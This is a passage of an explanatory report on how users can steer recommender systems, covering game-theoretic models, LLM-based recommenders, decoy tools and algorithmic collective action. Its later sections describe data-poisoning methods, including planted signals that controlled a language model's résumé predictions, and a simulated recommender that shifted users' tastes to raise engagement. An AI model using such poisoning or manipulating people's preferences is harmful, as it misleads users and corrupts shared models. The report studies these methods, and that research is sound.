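Cen and colleagues call a platform trustworthy to a given degree, κ, if a user gains nothing by behaving strategically and gets a long-run payoff of at least κ by behaving naturally. The second condition is necessary because a platform that showed only videos everyone hates would meet the first.

They recommend that platforms offer several algorithms and a meaningful way to give feedback. Someone who wants serious videos in the morning and silly ones at night could then choose a feed for each mood instead of keeping two accounts, and the platform would get a more accurate record of what that person wants to watch.

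But a platform may decide that earning trust isn't worth the expense if its users are unlikely to leave. Zuckerman argues in his complaint that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there and they can't take their connections elsewhere. If so, Meta can tolerate more distrust than one might expect from the model.

### Which responses the platforms can justify

Platforms have reasons to resist some of these tools. Decoy clicks, for example, can cost advertisers money, which justifies filtering the clicks and probably refusing to distribute software that makes them. It doesn't justify locking people out of ads they had saved, or banning the tool for a different reason.

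Security is a good reason for some limits on extensions and agents. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of a shopping account to another company, and a malicious extension could read a user's messages. A site may reasonably want to know which visits come from an AI agent. But Perplexity has a reason not to label its agent if the label only makes it easier for a competitor to block the agent. Goldman notes that site owners need some power to stop hostile traffic but will claim more than they need.

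Manifest V3 is the hardest case to judge because it both limits the harm a bad extension can do and weakens blockers that people chose and trust. Google could have let extensions that passed a strict review keep the abilities that Manifest V3 removed. This would have cost Google money and let some bad extensions through, but left the decision to users.

Other users' privacy matters when a tool copies their posts, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The privacy argument is weaker against a project that collects political ads, which advertisers pay to show to strangers. It hardly applies to Barclay's extension, which changed only whom a user followed.

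YouTube shares advertising revenue with many creators, so a viewer who blocks ads may deprive both Google and the creator of income. It is fair to ask that viewer to accept ads or pay for a subscription. It is less fair to demand that they also accept tracking, since a site can choose ads by the subject of the video. A creator's need for income does not oblige anyone to keep scrolling, so it does not justify banning a tool that empties a feed.

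### What makes a platform fight, ignore or adopt a method

A rough estimate of what a tool costs a platform is:

Annual loss = number of users × yearly ad revenue per user × share of that revenue lost

According to Zuckerman's complaint, Meta's revenue in 2023 was more than $134 billion, nearly 98% of it from ads, and Facebook had nearly 3 billion users. That is about $44 in ad revenue per user per year, although some of it came from Instagram and Americans bring in much more than the average. If 50,000 average users stopped seeing any ads, Meta would lose about $2.2 million a year, or less than 0.002% of its ad revenue.

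So a company that threatens the developer of a small tool may be more concerned about what it would lose if the tool spread than about the immediate loss, which is too small to explain the threat. With 50 million users, the same calculation gives a loss of $2.2 billion. Acting early costs little, because a letter may be enough to stop one developer, whereas banning millions of users would be expensive and unpopular.

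Platforms are more likely to act early against visible tools. AdNauseam was in Google's store and was an open protest against Google's business. Unfollow Everything had a public name and had attracted researchers. When someone skips crash videos or pins a different feed, the platform has no product to remove and no developer to sue.

Platforms tend to adopt methods that reduce annoyance without reducing revenue. Many now let users describe the feed they want, and Meta's survey-based ranking increased engagement. Meta has less reason to offer a chronological feed that stays on, because people use it less, and in the Netherlands it did so only after a court order.

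This pattern comes from public cases, which are mostly disputes because platforms rarely announce that they have decided to ignore something. A tool that has survived for years may be legally safe, or the company may not yet have thought it worth sending a legal letter.

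## Whether one user can steer a stronger optimizer

Anyone trying to steer a feed is at a disadvantage, even if the platform never bans tools or closes accounts, because the recommender is trained on data from millions of people and may predict a user's next click better than the user can. In mathematical models, how much one person can achieve by choosing what to watch depends largely on how far ahead that person plans.

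### Deciding what to open but not when to stop

Shirali models the user as a reflective self that decides whether to open an item and an impulsive self that decides how long to spend on it. The recommender's objective is to maximize total time spent.

Suppose there are only two kinds of item, crash videos and knife-sharpening videos. Crash videos hold everyone's attention longer. Crash fans also value them more, but knife fans get more out of the knife videos. A session works as follows:

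1. The system starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to be a knife fan.
2. It recommends the kind of video that it expects to produce the most viewing over the rest of the session.
3. The user accepts or refuses.
4. The system updates its estimate and recommends again. It learns only from whether the user accepted, because the length of viewing reflects impulse.

One person can be a knife fan at some times and a crash fan at others. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but would happily listen to a favourite, distracting singer in the evening.

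This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here the users commit first, and the system learns their strategies from its data. In the game by Haupt and colleagues, the platform commits first.

If a knife fan accepts every crash video, the system gains no viewing time by showing them anything else, even if it has identified them exactly. To get knife videos instead, they have to accept crash videos so rarely that knife videos produce more viewing. If a crash video holds them for 40 seconds and a knife video for 20, they must accept fewer than half of the crash videos.

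The system may still start the session with a crash video, because crash fans are numerous or watch for a long time. Crash fans never refuse these videos, so the knife fan can identify themselves by refusing one, and will get knife videos from then on.

### How far ahead the user has to plan

Refusing a crash video means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Let r(a) be the value of a crash video to a knife fan and r(b) the value of a knife video. When other users outweigh the knife fan, refusing is worthwhile only if:

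Planning horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The horizon is roughly the number of recommendations the person takes into account. (Formally, someone who gives each recommendation 80% of the weight of the one before has a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5.)

Suppose a knife video is worth 1 point to a user and a crash video 0.8. Over five recommendations, accepting every crash video gives the user 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. Refusing the first crash video gives 0 points, and the four knife videos that follow give 4. The two choices are equal over five recommendations, so only a user who looks further ahead than that will refuse.

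| Value of a crash video | Horizon needed | Points lost over 100 recommendations by never refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 |

The user has to plan furthest ahead when the two kinds of video are almost equally good, which is when a bad feed does the least harm. If a crash video is worth nothing to the user, a horizon of only 1 is enough to refuse it, so almost anyone would. The model therefore applies best to videos that are fairly enjoyable but crowd out something better, and it doesn't explain why people open videos they know they will regret.

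### What a "Not interested" button adds

Shirali then gives the user a button that takes a little effort to press and tells the system that they don't want crash videos. The user must still refuse some crash videos after pressing it, because the system in this model optimizes only for viewing. A knife fan who pressed the button but watched everything would still watch the most when shown crash videos.

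The button does let the user watch some crash videos while sending a clear message. If crash videos hold attention twice as long, the user can accept just under half of them. With a crash video worth 0.8 and a press that costs 0.05, the first recommendation brings about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.35 points instead of nothing. The required horizon becomes:

(1 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.25

For a crash video worth 0.95, the horizon falls from 20 to 11.5.

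The button helps less when content is more gripping. If crash videos hold attention ten times as long, the user can accept only one in ten, and the horizon for the 0.8 case falls only from 5 to 4.85. The button also helps less when it is harder to press. In the 3.25 case, the benefit would vanish if pressing it subtracted 0.4 points, which is a reason to object to buttons hidden in menus.

The result fits the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which "Not interested" usually worked better than skipping. But TikTok may respond to the button for other reasons, such as a penalty in its scoring formula.

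### When a far-sighted system is easier to steer

One might expect a system that plans further ahead to be harder to influence, but Shirali shows that it can be easier.

Suppose four in five users are knife fans, and the rest are crash fans who refuse every knife video. Viewing times are 40 and 20 seconds, as before. The system has to choose the first video before it has evidence of which kind of fan the user is.

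- If it opens with a knife video and the user is a crash fan, it loses 40 seconds of viewing once. The refusal identifies the user, and the system switches.
- If it opens with a crash video and the user is a knife fan, it keeps showing crash videos until the user refuses one. Someone who accepts a quarter of them produces an average of 10 seconds of viewing per crash video, half of what a knife video would have produced.

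A system that looks only one video ahead will open with knife videos as long as knife fans accept no more than 25% of crash videos. A system that looks ten videos ahead also counts the viewing it would lose later in the session by continuing to show crash videos to someone who hasn't yet refused one, so it opens with knife videos as long as knife fans accept no more than about 32%. Knife fans can therefore accept more crash videos and still get the feed they want.

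The advantage is limited. If knife fans made up less than two-thirds of users in this example, the system would open with crash videos no matter how far ahead it looked, and knife fans would have to make the same sacrifice as before. Looking ahead would also make no difference if crash fans had no influence on the system.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that users know what each kind of video is worth to them, that their tastes never change, and that the system has full information about every group's strategy. The model leaves out video makers, who might respond by producing more crash videos.

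Each "user" in the model is a group of people with the same tastes and strategy. This matters because the system can recognize a refusal only if it has data on how people who refuse behave. Someone who invents a private code, such as pausing every knife video twice, can't expect it to work.

### When impulse also starts the next video

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self has more power than the reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After that, the user continues to the next video whenever the current one appeals to the impulsive self, and the reflective self can end the session only after a video that lacks this appeal.

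The model has four quantities:

- p is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants another.
- v is the average value of a video the user wants.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.

If the user opens the app, the averages are:

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

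Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the videos the user wants, and the part with p covers the videos they watch after they have had enough. Each extra video gives the user no benefit and takes time worth W.

Suppose v is 1.3, W is 1, and the user wants ten videos. The platform then changes the feed in one of two ways:

| Feed | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Net value |
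|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |

A platform that sees only the total can't tell these two changes apart. If it keeps making the feed slightly more tempting, the user will be better off never opening the app, and viewing will fall from 13 videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

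If videos become more valuable to the user as they become more tempting, the user may be better off at first and worse off only later.

The platform in this model is designed to benefit its users but lacks information about what they value, so a good survey could solve much of the problem. Shirali's system already has this information and pursues viewing time anyway, so users have to withhold some of that time to change its behaviour. A real company probably both lacks information and pursues viewing time, in which case users should answer surveys honestly and also refuse what they don't want.

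Which model fits better depends on the app. YouTube's homepage offers a choice of thumbnails, much as in Shirali's game. TikTok presents the next video without offering a choice, so someone who means to refuse it may already be watching. The horizons calculated above are therefore probably too short for a feed like TikTok's. Closing the app, or making it harder to open, relies less on resisting each video.

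### Language models inside the recommender

Platforms have recently begun building recommenders from language models, which could widen the gap between system and user. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe one that YouTube uses to pick candidates for both long videos and Shorts:

1. Each video gets a short series of codes, called a Semantic ID, that reflects its content. Videos with similar content, or that people often watch together, get similar codes.
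2. Google's language model Gemini trains further on a mixture of viewing histories and information about videos, such as titles and captions.
3. It then learns to write the codes of the video a user is likely to click next.
4. YouTube looks up the video that matches those codes. Fewer than 5% of the codes that the model writes match no video.

Older systems store a separate entry for each of millions of videos and learn about each one mainly from clicks. PLUM can apply what it learned from one knife-sharpening video to another. It also spread 95% of its recommendations over 2.6 times as many long videos as the older model did, and 13 times as many Shorts. That wider spread should help people with unusual tastes.

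The live tests found modest improvements:

| Test | Change compared with the existing system |
|---|---|
| PLUM, long videos | Click rate up 0.76%, satisfaction up 0.06% |
| PLUM, Shorts | Click rate up 4.96%, satisfaction up 0.39% |
| Semantic IDs on a large video site | "Satisfied engagement" up 0.06% to 0.09% across the site |
| Ads in WeChat Channels | Click rate up 1.16%, dislike rate down 2.02% |

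The third row comes from *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) and the last from *S-GRec* (2026), which used a language model's judgments to train an ad system without running that model for each ad. In the PLUM comparison, YouTube's best existing model got the same number of extra places in the candidate pool as PLUM.

These are gains over systems that engineers had refined for years, and even a small percentage matters to a company with billions of viewers. They don't suggest that the recommender has suddenly become much harder for an individual user to steer. But click rates are weak evidence of how well a system could identify or influence a particular person.

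Other platforms have made similar changes. LinkedIn uses numerical summaries produced by a language model to find relevant posts from people a user doesn't follow (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*). X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1 and claimed in its January 2026 documentation to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", PPC Land reported. But X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, so a recommender built from a language model does not necessarily take instructions in words.

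### Learning more from fewer signals

When a system needs fewer signals to detect an interest, such as knives, users can get better recommendations with less effort, but they also have a harder time hiding that interest.

In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues tested how much a language model can learn from what people write. Using six large datasets from Amazon and Goodreads, they compared GPT-5 with collaborative filtering, the standard method. Collaborative filtering learned from many users' past choices, while GPT-5 read each user's old reviews and descriptions of the items, without any training on those choices.

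GPT-5 did about as well as collaborative filtering trained on roughly a million interactions. The two performed equally at 300,000 to a million interactions on Goodreads and 800,000 to 10 million on Amazon. These are totals across all users, so they don't show how many of one person's clicks that person's review is worth.

Cruz and colleagues explain that a click records a single choice, while a review mentions qualities that many items share. A viewer who comments "I can't stand watching people get hurt" has told a language model something about crashes, boxing and surgery. Someone who buries their clicks among decoys but writes honest comments may therefore hide very little. (Most people don't review the videos they watch, so the method would have less to read on a social feed.)

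Recommenders also now use longer histories. In one part of the PLUM research, the model used about 100 recent videos. *GEMs* (2026) describes a live test at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that compared a model designed for long histories with one that used only the latest 256 interactions. *SepLRM* (2026) reports that ByteDance, which developed TikTok, has tested models on advertising and shopping with histories of 10,000 and 5,000 entries.

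The typical TikTok user watches 90 videos a day. At that rate, new viewing would replace a history of 100 videos in just over a day, but a history of 10,000 would take almost four months. This estimate is rough because ad and shopping histories include other actions, and a model can give recent behaviour more weight. Still, as histories grow, someone who relies only on new viewing may have to wait longer, and deleting old entries, where the platform allows it, becomes more useful.

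### Defences that later models undo

Decoys have to fool a company's future models as well as its current ones. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is difficult.

Fawkes and LowKey are tools that make tiny changes to photos before people post them. If a company trains a facial recognition model on the altered photos, the model should fail to recognize the same person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. In tests, the tools worked well against one older model, which misidentified 55% to 77% of protected people's pictures, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

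A company can defeat this protection in two ways. It can run the public tool on photos it already has and train a model to match the altered and original versions. A model trained this way recognized protected people as reliably as unprotected people. The company can also detect altered photos, which a detector built by the researchers did with 99.8% precision and recall.

The company can also wait for recognition models to improve. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, when its developers released a stronger version. A recognition model called MagFace, published in March 2021, resisted both versions even though it was not designed to counter Fawkes.

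Upgrading the photo-altering tool doesn't fix photos already altered with the old version. When the stronger version had altered all of a person's photos, it fooled one model every time. When the old version had altered half of them instead, the model's error rate fell to 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can't be an arms race, because users can't change the photos a company has already collected, while the company can apply each new model to all of them.

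#### How far the argument applies to feeds

Like altered photos, decoys can fail long after a company collects them. An ad company can install AdNauseam or HARPO, record the decoys, train a filter to recognize them and apply it to years of stored logs. Decoys that disguise a user's browsing history today may therefore be easy to filter out in 2030.

Other parts of the argument transfer less well:

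| What the argument relies on | Facial recognition | Feeds and ad profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The secret stays the same | A face changes little in ten years | Many interests change, but a religion or chronic illness may not |
| The user can't take back the data | Whoever copied the photo keeps it | Users can delete some histories, but other companies may hold copies |
| The user can't see whether the defence works | The company keeps its model secret | The user sees the feed, but only part of the profile |

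Decoys are more useful for hiding a passing interest from advertisers than for keeping a lasting fact secret. A company gains little from learning about someone's 2026 interest in tents after that person gave up camping in 2028.

Training a feed has an advantage over using decoys because the user doesn't have to fool anyone and can keep adjusting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the advantage also shifts to a person who changes their appearance in front of a camera, because the company has already fixed its model and the person can respond to it. Similarly, a user who sees too many crash videos one day can refuse more of them the next.

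Committing first helps users in Shirali's game because they want the system to recognize them, but it hurts Fawkes users because they want to avoid recognition. So better prediction is a much bigger threat to people who hide from a recommender than to people who try to give it information.

### When the system changes what the user wants

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's tastes are fixed. A far-sighted recommender could also increase engagement by shifting those tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

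*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The researchers compared a system that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They then penalized the second system for steering users away from their original tastes or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

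| Score for the items users chose | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, given users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system achieved the most engagement by moving users towards tastes it could satisfy easily. By the users' original standards, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this but lost some engagement. It also worked when the system had to learn from records of past behaviour how tastes change, and those records are all a real platform would have.

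The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but the researchers chose conditions in which the system would act on it. They acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause undesirable changes in practice. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found that a ranked feed can shift political opinions, but it doesn't show that the ranking did so because changed opinions made people easier to engage.

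This possibility weakens Shirali's more optimistic result. If the feed gradually raises a crash video's value to a knife fan from 0.8 to 0.95, the horizon needed to justify refusing it rises from 5 recommendations to 20. The user also has less reason to complain, because they enjoy crash videos almost as much as knife videos. Foresight makes a system easier to steer when tastes are fixed, but it can make the system harder to steer when the system can change those tastes.

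Defining what the system should do instead is hard. If someone learns to love opera from a feed, the change is probably for the better, but a rule that protected their original tastes would have prevented it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. Each could either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

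A user can at least write down their aims before changing a feed, then reread them six months later and ask whether they have changed their mind for reasons they accept.

### Recommenders that take instructions

Language models also let users state their preferences more clearly. In Shirali's game, the knife fan has to give up enjoyable videos because refusing them is almost the only way to signal a preference. A platform that acts on written requests could make that unnecessary.

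Spotify has come closest to reporting how well this works in a system used by millions. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes written taste profiles that Spotify generates from listening behaviour and other data, and that listeners can correct with feedback. Combining these profiles with Spotify's usual numerical ones improved a measure of how well it predicted future tracks by 0.6% and a measure of search ranking by 2.2%.

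The profiles responded to requests for more of something but handled negation and short-term changes in taste poorly. The problem with negation matters because many people who want to change a feed want less of something. Until such systems improve, "show me knife sharpening and woodwork" may work better than "no more car crashes". The profile may also change too slowly for someone who wants sad songs for one evening.

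In August 2026, Google announced that people could use their own words to ask for more or less of a topic in Discover, its feed of articles and videos. 1492.vision, a company that tracks Discover for publishers, reports in *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026) that the system turns a request such as "less anxiety-inducing news" into instructions to show more or less of something, which take effect when the feed refreshes. The company also says that most of the items that reach people this way had almost never appeared in Discover before. If so, a written request can bring in material that clicks alone would probably not surface.

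Spotify's is the only one of these systems with published findings on steering, and the figures above measure prediction rather than user control. A platform can interpret a request correctly and still give it little weight. In Shirali's terms, the system has identified the knife fan, but the platform may still earn more by showing crash videos.

### Letting software do the planning

A software agent working for the user could take over the task people find hardest, sticking to a rule while scrolling. Late at night, someone may think no further ahead than the next video, but software can apply the same rule to the hundredth video as to the first. If it removes crash videos before they appear, the user doesn't have to resist them.

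In *Filter Bubbles Fixed by Putting LLM Agents on User Side*, Voss (2026) describes iAgent, a language-model agent that sits between the user and the recommender. In its developers' own tests, iAgent improved ranking scores by up to 16.6% over the best earlier methods, with the largest gains where the recommender had little data. These scores don't measure whether people were happier with their feeds a month later.

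A user may have access to a stronger language model than the platform uses. The PLUM model in YouTube's live tests used about 900 million parameters at a time, partly because it has to be affordable at YouTube's scale. A user can pay to run a much larger model on a few dozen posts. That model may analyze each post better, but the user doesn't have YouTube's records of what billions of other people watched next.

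The agent also needs information about what its user values. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser extension that learns only from a person's activity would make the same mistake as the platform.

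## What changes when users act together

A person who skips crash videos for a week can change their own feed but has almost no effect on anyone else's. On a service with ten million equally active users, one person supplies one ten-millionth of the data for training the shared model. Altering a single playlist also has little impact, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

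Even a large group has to agree on what to promote and how, so that the same unusual pattern appears in the data many times. If a thousand people each promote a different video, each video still has only one supporter. Most of the groups below want the model to learn something specific, whereas AdNauseam's developers hoped that its users would collectively make the shared data less useful.

### Planting a signal

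*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a group of users has to be to change what a model learns. In the paper's basic strategy, members add an agreed signal to their data and attach the label they want the model to learn.

Suppose a video site asks people to label what they upload and trains a model on their choices. A group of knife-sharpening hobbyists adds an odd tag to all its videos and labels them "educational". The group succeeds if the model then calls other videos with the tag educational. A corrected version of the paper from 2024 guarantees a success rate of at least:

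S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

| Term | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Chance that an ordinary video gets the label once someone adds the tag | To be calculated |
| α | The group's share of the data | 1% |
| ξ | Upper limit on the share of ordinary videos that already have the tag | 0.1% |
| Δ | The most by which "educational" trails the commonest label among ordinary videos with the tag | 0.8 (10% against 90%) |
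| ε | How far the model's probabilities may be from those in the data | 0.05 |

The middle bracket comes to 0.9, so S is at least 1 − 99 × 0.9 × 0.001, or about 91%.

Counting videos helps explain the result. Out of 100,000 videos, the group supplies 1,000 with the tag, and at most 99 others have it by coincidence, so nearly everything the model can learn about the tag comes from the group. If the group shrinks to 0.1% of the data, it supplies only 100 tagged videos, up to 100 others have the tag by coincidence, and the guarantee falls to 10%.

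Users acting together need a much smaller share of the data when their shared signal is rare. If they use a rare tag, 0.9% of the data is enough to guarantee 90% success. If 10% of ordinary videos already have the tag, the same guarantee requires 47%.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. The group inserted a small, otherwise unused dash every 20 words. When it could also change the skill labels, it controlled the predictions by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill. This could get the skill onto the model's list, but not reliably into first place.

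Longer training made the model easier to steer, because a model that fits its data closely also learns the planted pattern.

The bound applies to a model that sorts items into classes, and it assumes the company does not respond. A feed also ranks items against each other, so a label alone may not get a video shown.

### Promoting a song through playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested collective action on a recommender that the music service Deezer had used for all its customers. The recommender suggests songs to continue a playlist. The researchers trained it on about a million Spotify playlists and simulated fans who wanted to promote a new song. Each fan changed one playlist:

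1. The fans estimate how often each song appears across the service, for example from public play counts.
2. Each fan finds the rarest song in their playlist.
3. They insert the new song directly after it.

The position matters because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. Thousands of playlists show what people put after a hit, so a few fans can't change that pattern. But nearly half of the songs in the data appear only once, and a single insertion after one of those may be the strongest evidence the model has of what follows it.

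The researchers measured amplification, the share of playlists that get the song as a recommendation divided by the share that the fans altered. An amplification of 1 means the song is recommended in proportion to its presence in the data.

| Playlists altered | Amplification at a random position | Amplification after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 |
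| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 |

Amplification reached about 25 at best, which was 40 times the figure for an average song that appeared equally often. The reach was still small, since an amplification of 22.8 with 200 altered playlists puts the song in the recommendations for about one playlist in 220.

Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular ones. A group with 2% of playlists achieved an amplification of about 10 this way, enough to reach roughly a fifth of all playlists.

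Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that would have suited the playlist. The displaced songs ranged from obscure to popular, and no particular artist lost much. Members' own recommendations stayed about as good as before.

The fans need decent information about which songs are rare. Using play counts collected from Spotify's website in 2024, a group with 1% of playlists achieved more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half. The playlists, however, dated from 2010 to 2017.

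Baumann and Mendler-Dünner calculate that a 25-fold amplification could hypothetically turn $40 in royalties into $1,000. The calculation assumes that people play what the service recommends, which the simulation could not test.

### Boosting videos for other people

Some people already try to influence what others see. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 57 of 100 people thought their actions affected other users' recommendations. Twenty had deliberately engaged with something to spread it, mostly to support creators or causes they liked. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Twenty had deliberately held back from engaging, often to avoid spreading political or harmful posts, and eight people had done both. Hardt and colleagues mention a similar tactic, in which people share a screenshot of a harmful post so that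 the original gets no engagement.

Fedorova and colleagues then built a game-theoretic model to find out when this helps. The platform can't learn everyone's taste for every item, so it looks for broad patterns in the ratings (which include likes, views and other engagement) and drops any that are too weak. The first patterns it drops are tastes that few people share.

In an invented example, a thousand football fans rate football videos 5 and knife videos 0, while nine knife fans do the opposite. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 158 for football and 15 for knives. If the platform drops every pattern below 20, its model retains nothing about knives, and it shows football to everyone.

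Some football fans now decide to help by engaging with knife videos they don't care about. Their ratings make the two patterns overlap, so the calculation becomes more complicated, but the results are as follows:

| What the football fans do | Strength of the weaker pattern | What knife fans see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0 | Football |
| 300 of them rate knife videos 1 | 20.8 | Knives |
| 12 of them rate knife videos 4 | 20.4 | Knives |
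| All 1,000 rate knife videos 1 | 14.7 | Football |

A dozen enthusiastic helpers can replace hundreds of lukewarm ones. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the campaign fails when everybody joins. If every football fan seems to like knives a little, the platform can attribute most of the knife ratings to liking football and no longer detects a separate taste for knives.

In the two successful cases, knife fans get what they want and football fans still get football, so total welfare rises and nobody's recommendations get worse. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this holds more generally if the helpers boost the item enough, but less than they boost their own favourites. If the football fans rated knife videos 6, they would start getting knife videos themselves.

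The campaign doesn't help if the platform already learns the minority's taste, or if the platform's threshold is too high for the helpers to reach. When it does work, it helps only the people who like the chosen item, so fans of other neglected subjects still get videos they don't want.

The welfare measure counts only how much people like their recommendations, not the time football fans spend watching knife videos for someone else's benefit. With 300 helpers and nine beneficiaries, counting that time could easily reverse the result.

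The platform may gain even if the users see their campaign as a protest, whether it wants accurate recommendations or engagement. Its recommendations improve, and in the first successful case engagement rises by 300 points.

To test the idea on real data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model to recommend young-adult books to users of Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They chose ten little-known authors. For interested readers, the original model recommended these authors' books over popular ones between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author. The researchers then altered the training data as if 80% of the people who mainly read popular books had each added one of the books to their shelf, along with an older book by one of the authors. The rates rose to between 90% and 100%, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

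The improvement is large, but it came with 80% of mainstream readers taking part, and few campaigns could recruit that many. The researchers expect smaller groups to work but didn't test any. The figures for each author also come from only 10 to 26 readers.

### When groups get in each other's way

A popular platform will have several campaigns running at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups each planted a signal in résumés. In some tests, a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when the other group also acted. In another test, on film ratings, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

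Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the success bound to cover rivals. If the model fits its data perfectly, a rival lowers the guarantee by:

Penalty = share of the rival's data that carries the group's signal × (rival's size / group's size)

If a rival as large as the knife-sharpening group puts the same odd tag on a quarter of its videos but labels them "entertainment", the hobbyists' guarantee falls by 25 percentage points. A rival three times as large would lower it by 75 points. The guarantee doesn't fall if the groups use different signals or want the same label, so allied campaigns benefit from comparing plans.

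A group needs to know something about its rivals to calculate this, but partial knowledge can be enough. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that need only rough information about the other groups' sizes and strategies, and the bounds held in tests on US Census data. Careless members can also act like a rival group. *Sync or Sink* treats both careless members and rival groups as extra sources of data mixed in with the group's own.

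### When the platform adapts

None of the experiments above ran on a live platform that could react. The closest live evidence comes from a platform's own campaign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment with a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' responses and changed the mix of topics in their feeds, and their engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. A short burst of unusual behaviour can therefore have lasting effects, although in this case it unintentionally made the platform more engaging.

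A group can't count on reaching other users. In the *CoSimRec* (2026) simulations, coordinated accounts reached ordinary users with some recommenders and datasets but not others. They did best when the timing of their activity, or its connections to what other people used, matched what the ranking already favored.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies users who pool the answers they get from a platform's model to find small changes to their own data that correct the model's mistakes. The platform could block this with defences, but they also made its model less accurate.

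A platform might be able to weaken a campaign without changing the model. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) sets out a theory in which people decide how much to take part after seeing what others post. The platform can raise participation by showing more posts from the keenest users, or lower it by showing more from the least keen. It doesn't have to delete anything, and in this theory users don't realize that the platform has chosen the posts for that purpose.

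### Why people leave it to others

Collective action has an old problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965: people who don't take part often enjoy the benefits anyway. Hardt and colleagues include this free-riding in a simple rule. A self-interested person joins only if:

S > c / (1 − γ)

S is both the group's success and the benefit a member gets from it, c is what a member gives up to take part, and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders get without taking part.

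If the effort of taking part equals a tenth of the benefit of success, and outsiders get 80% of that benefit, joining is worthwhile only once the group succeeds at least half the time. In the example with the odd tag, 0.18% of the data is enough to guarantee that success rate. Once the group is that large, everyone has a reason to join, so an organizer might only have to pay or persuade the first members. But if outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible, so purely selfish people would never form a group.

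Football fans who boost knife videos gain nothing for themselves, however many take part, so that kind of campaign depends on goodwill. It helps if the task is small. Adding one song to a playlist takes seconds, but people asked to watch dull videos to the end every night will probably stop after a week.

### Protest or manipulation

The methods that help an unknown musician also work for people with worse aims. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists could use their strategy for private gain, and that stars could use it to become even more dominant. Anyone can also copy a planted signal. Once the hobbyists have trained the model to associate their tag with educational content, someone else can put the tag on a compilation of car crashes.

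Companies have long dealt with shilling, in which someone promotes a product through fake accounts and ratings. A platform can look for fake accounts, but a record label that pays 200 real fans to add a song to their playlists leaves the same data as 200 fans who add it because they love it. Each playlist is genuine and differs from the original by one song, so it stays pleasant to listen to and the change is hard to spot.

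A filter that discounts sudden, coordinated engagement would therefore stop both the paid campaign and the volunteers. *Test-Time Collective Action* describes it as an open question whether such defences would in practice block people correcting a model's mistakes more often than people abusing it.

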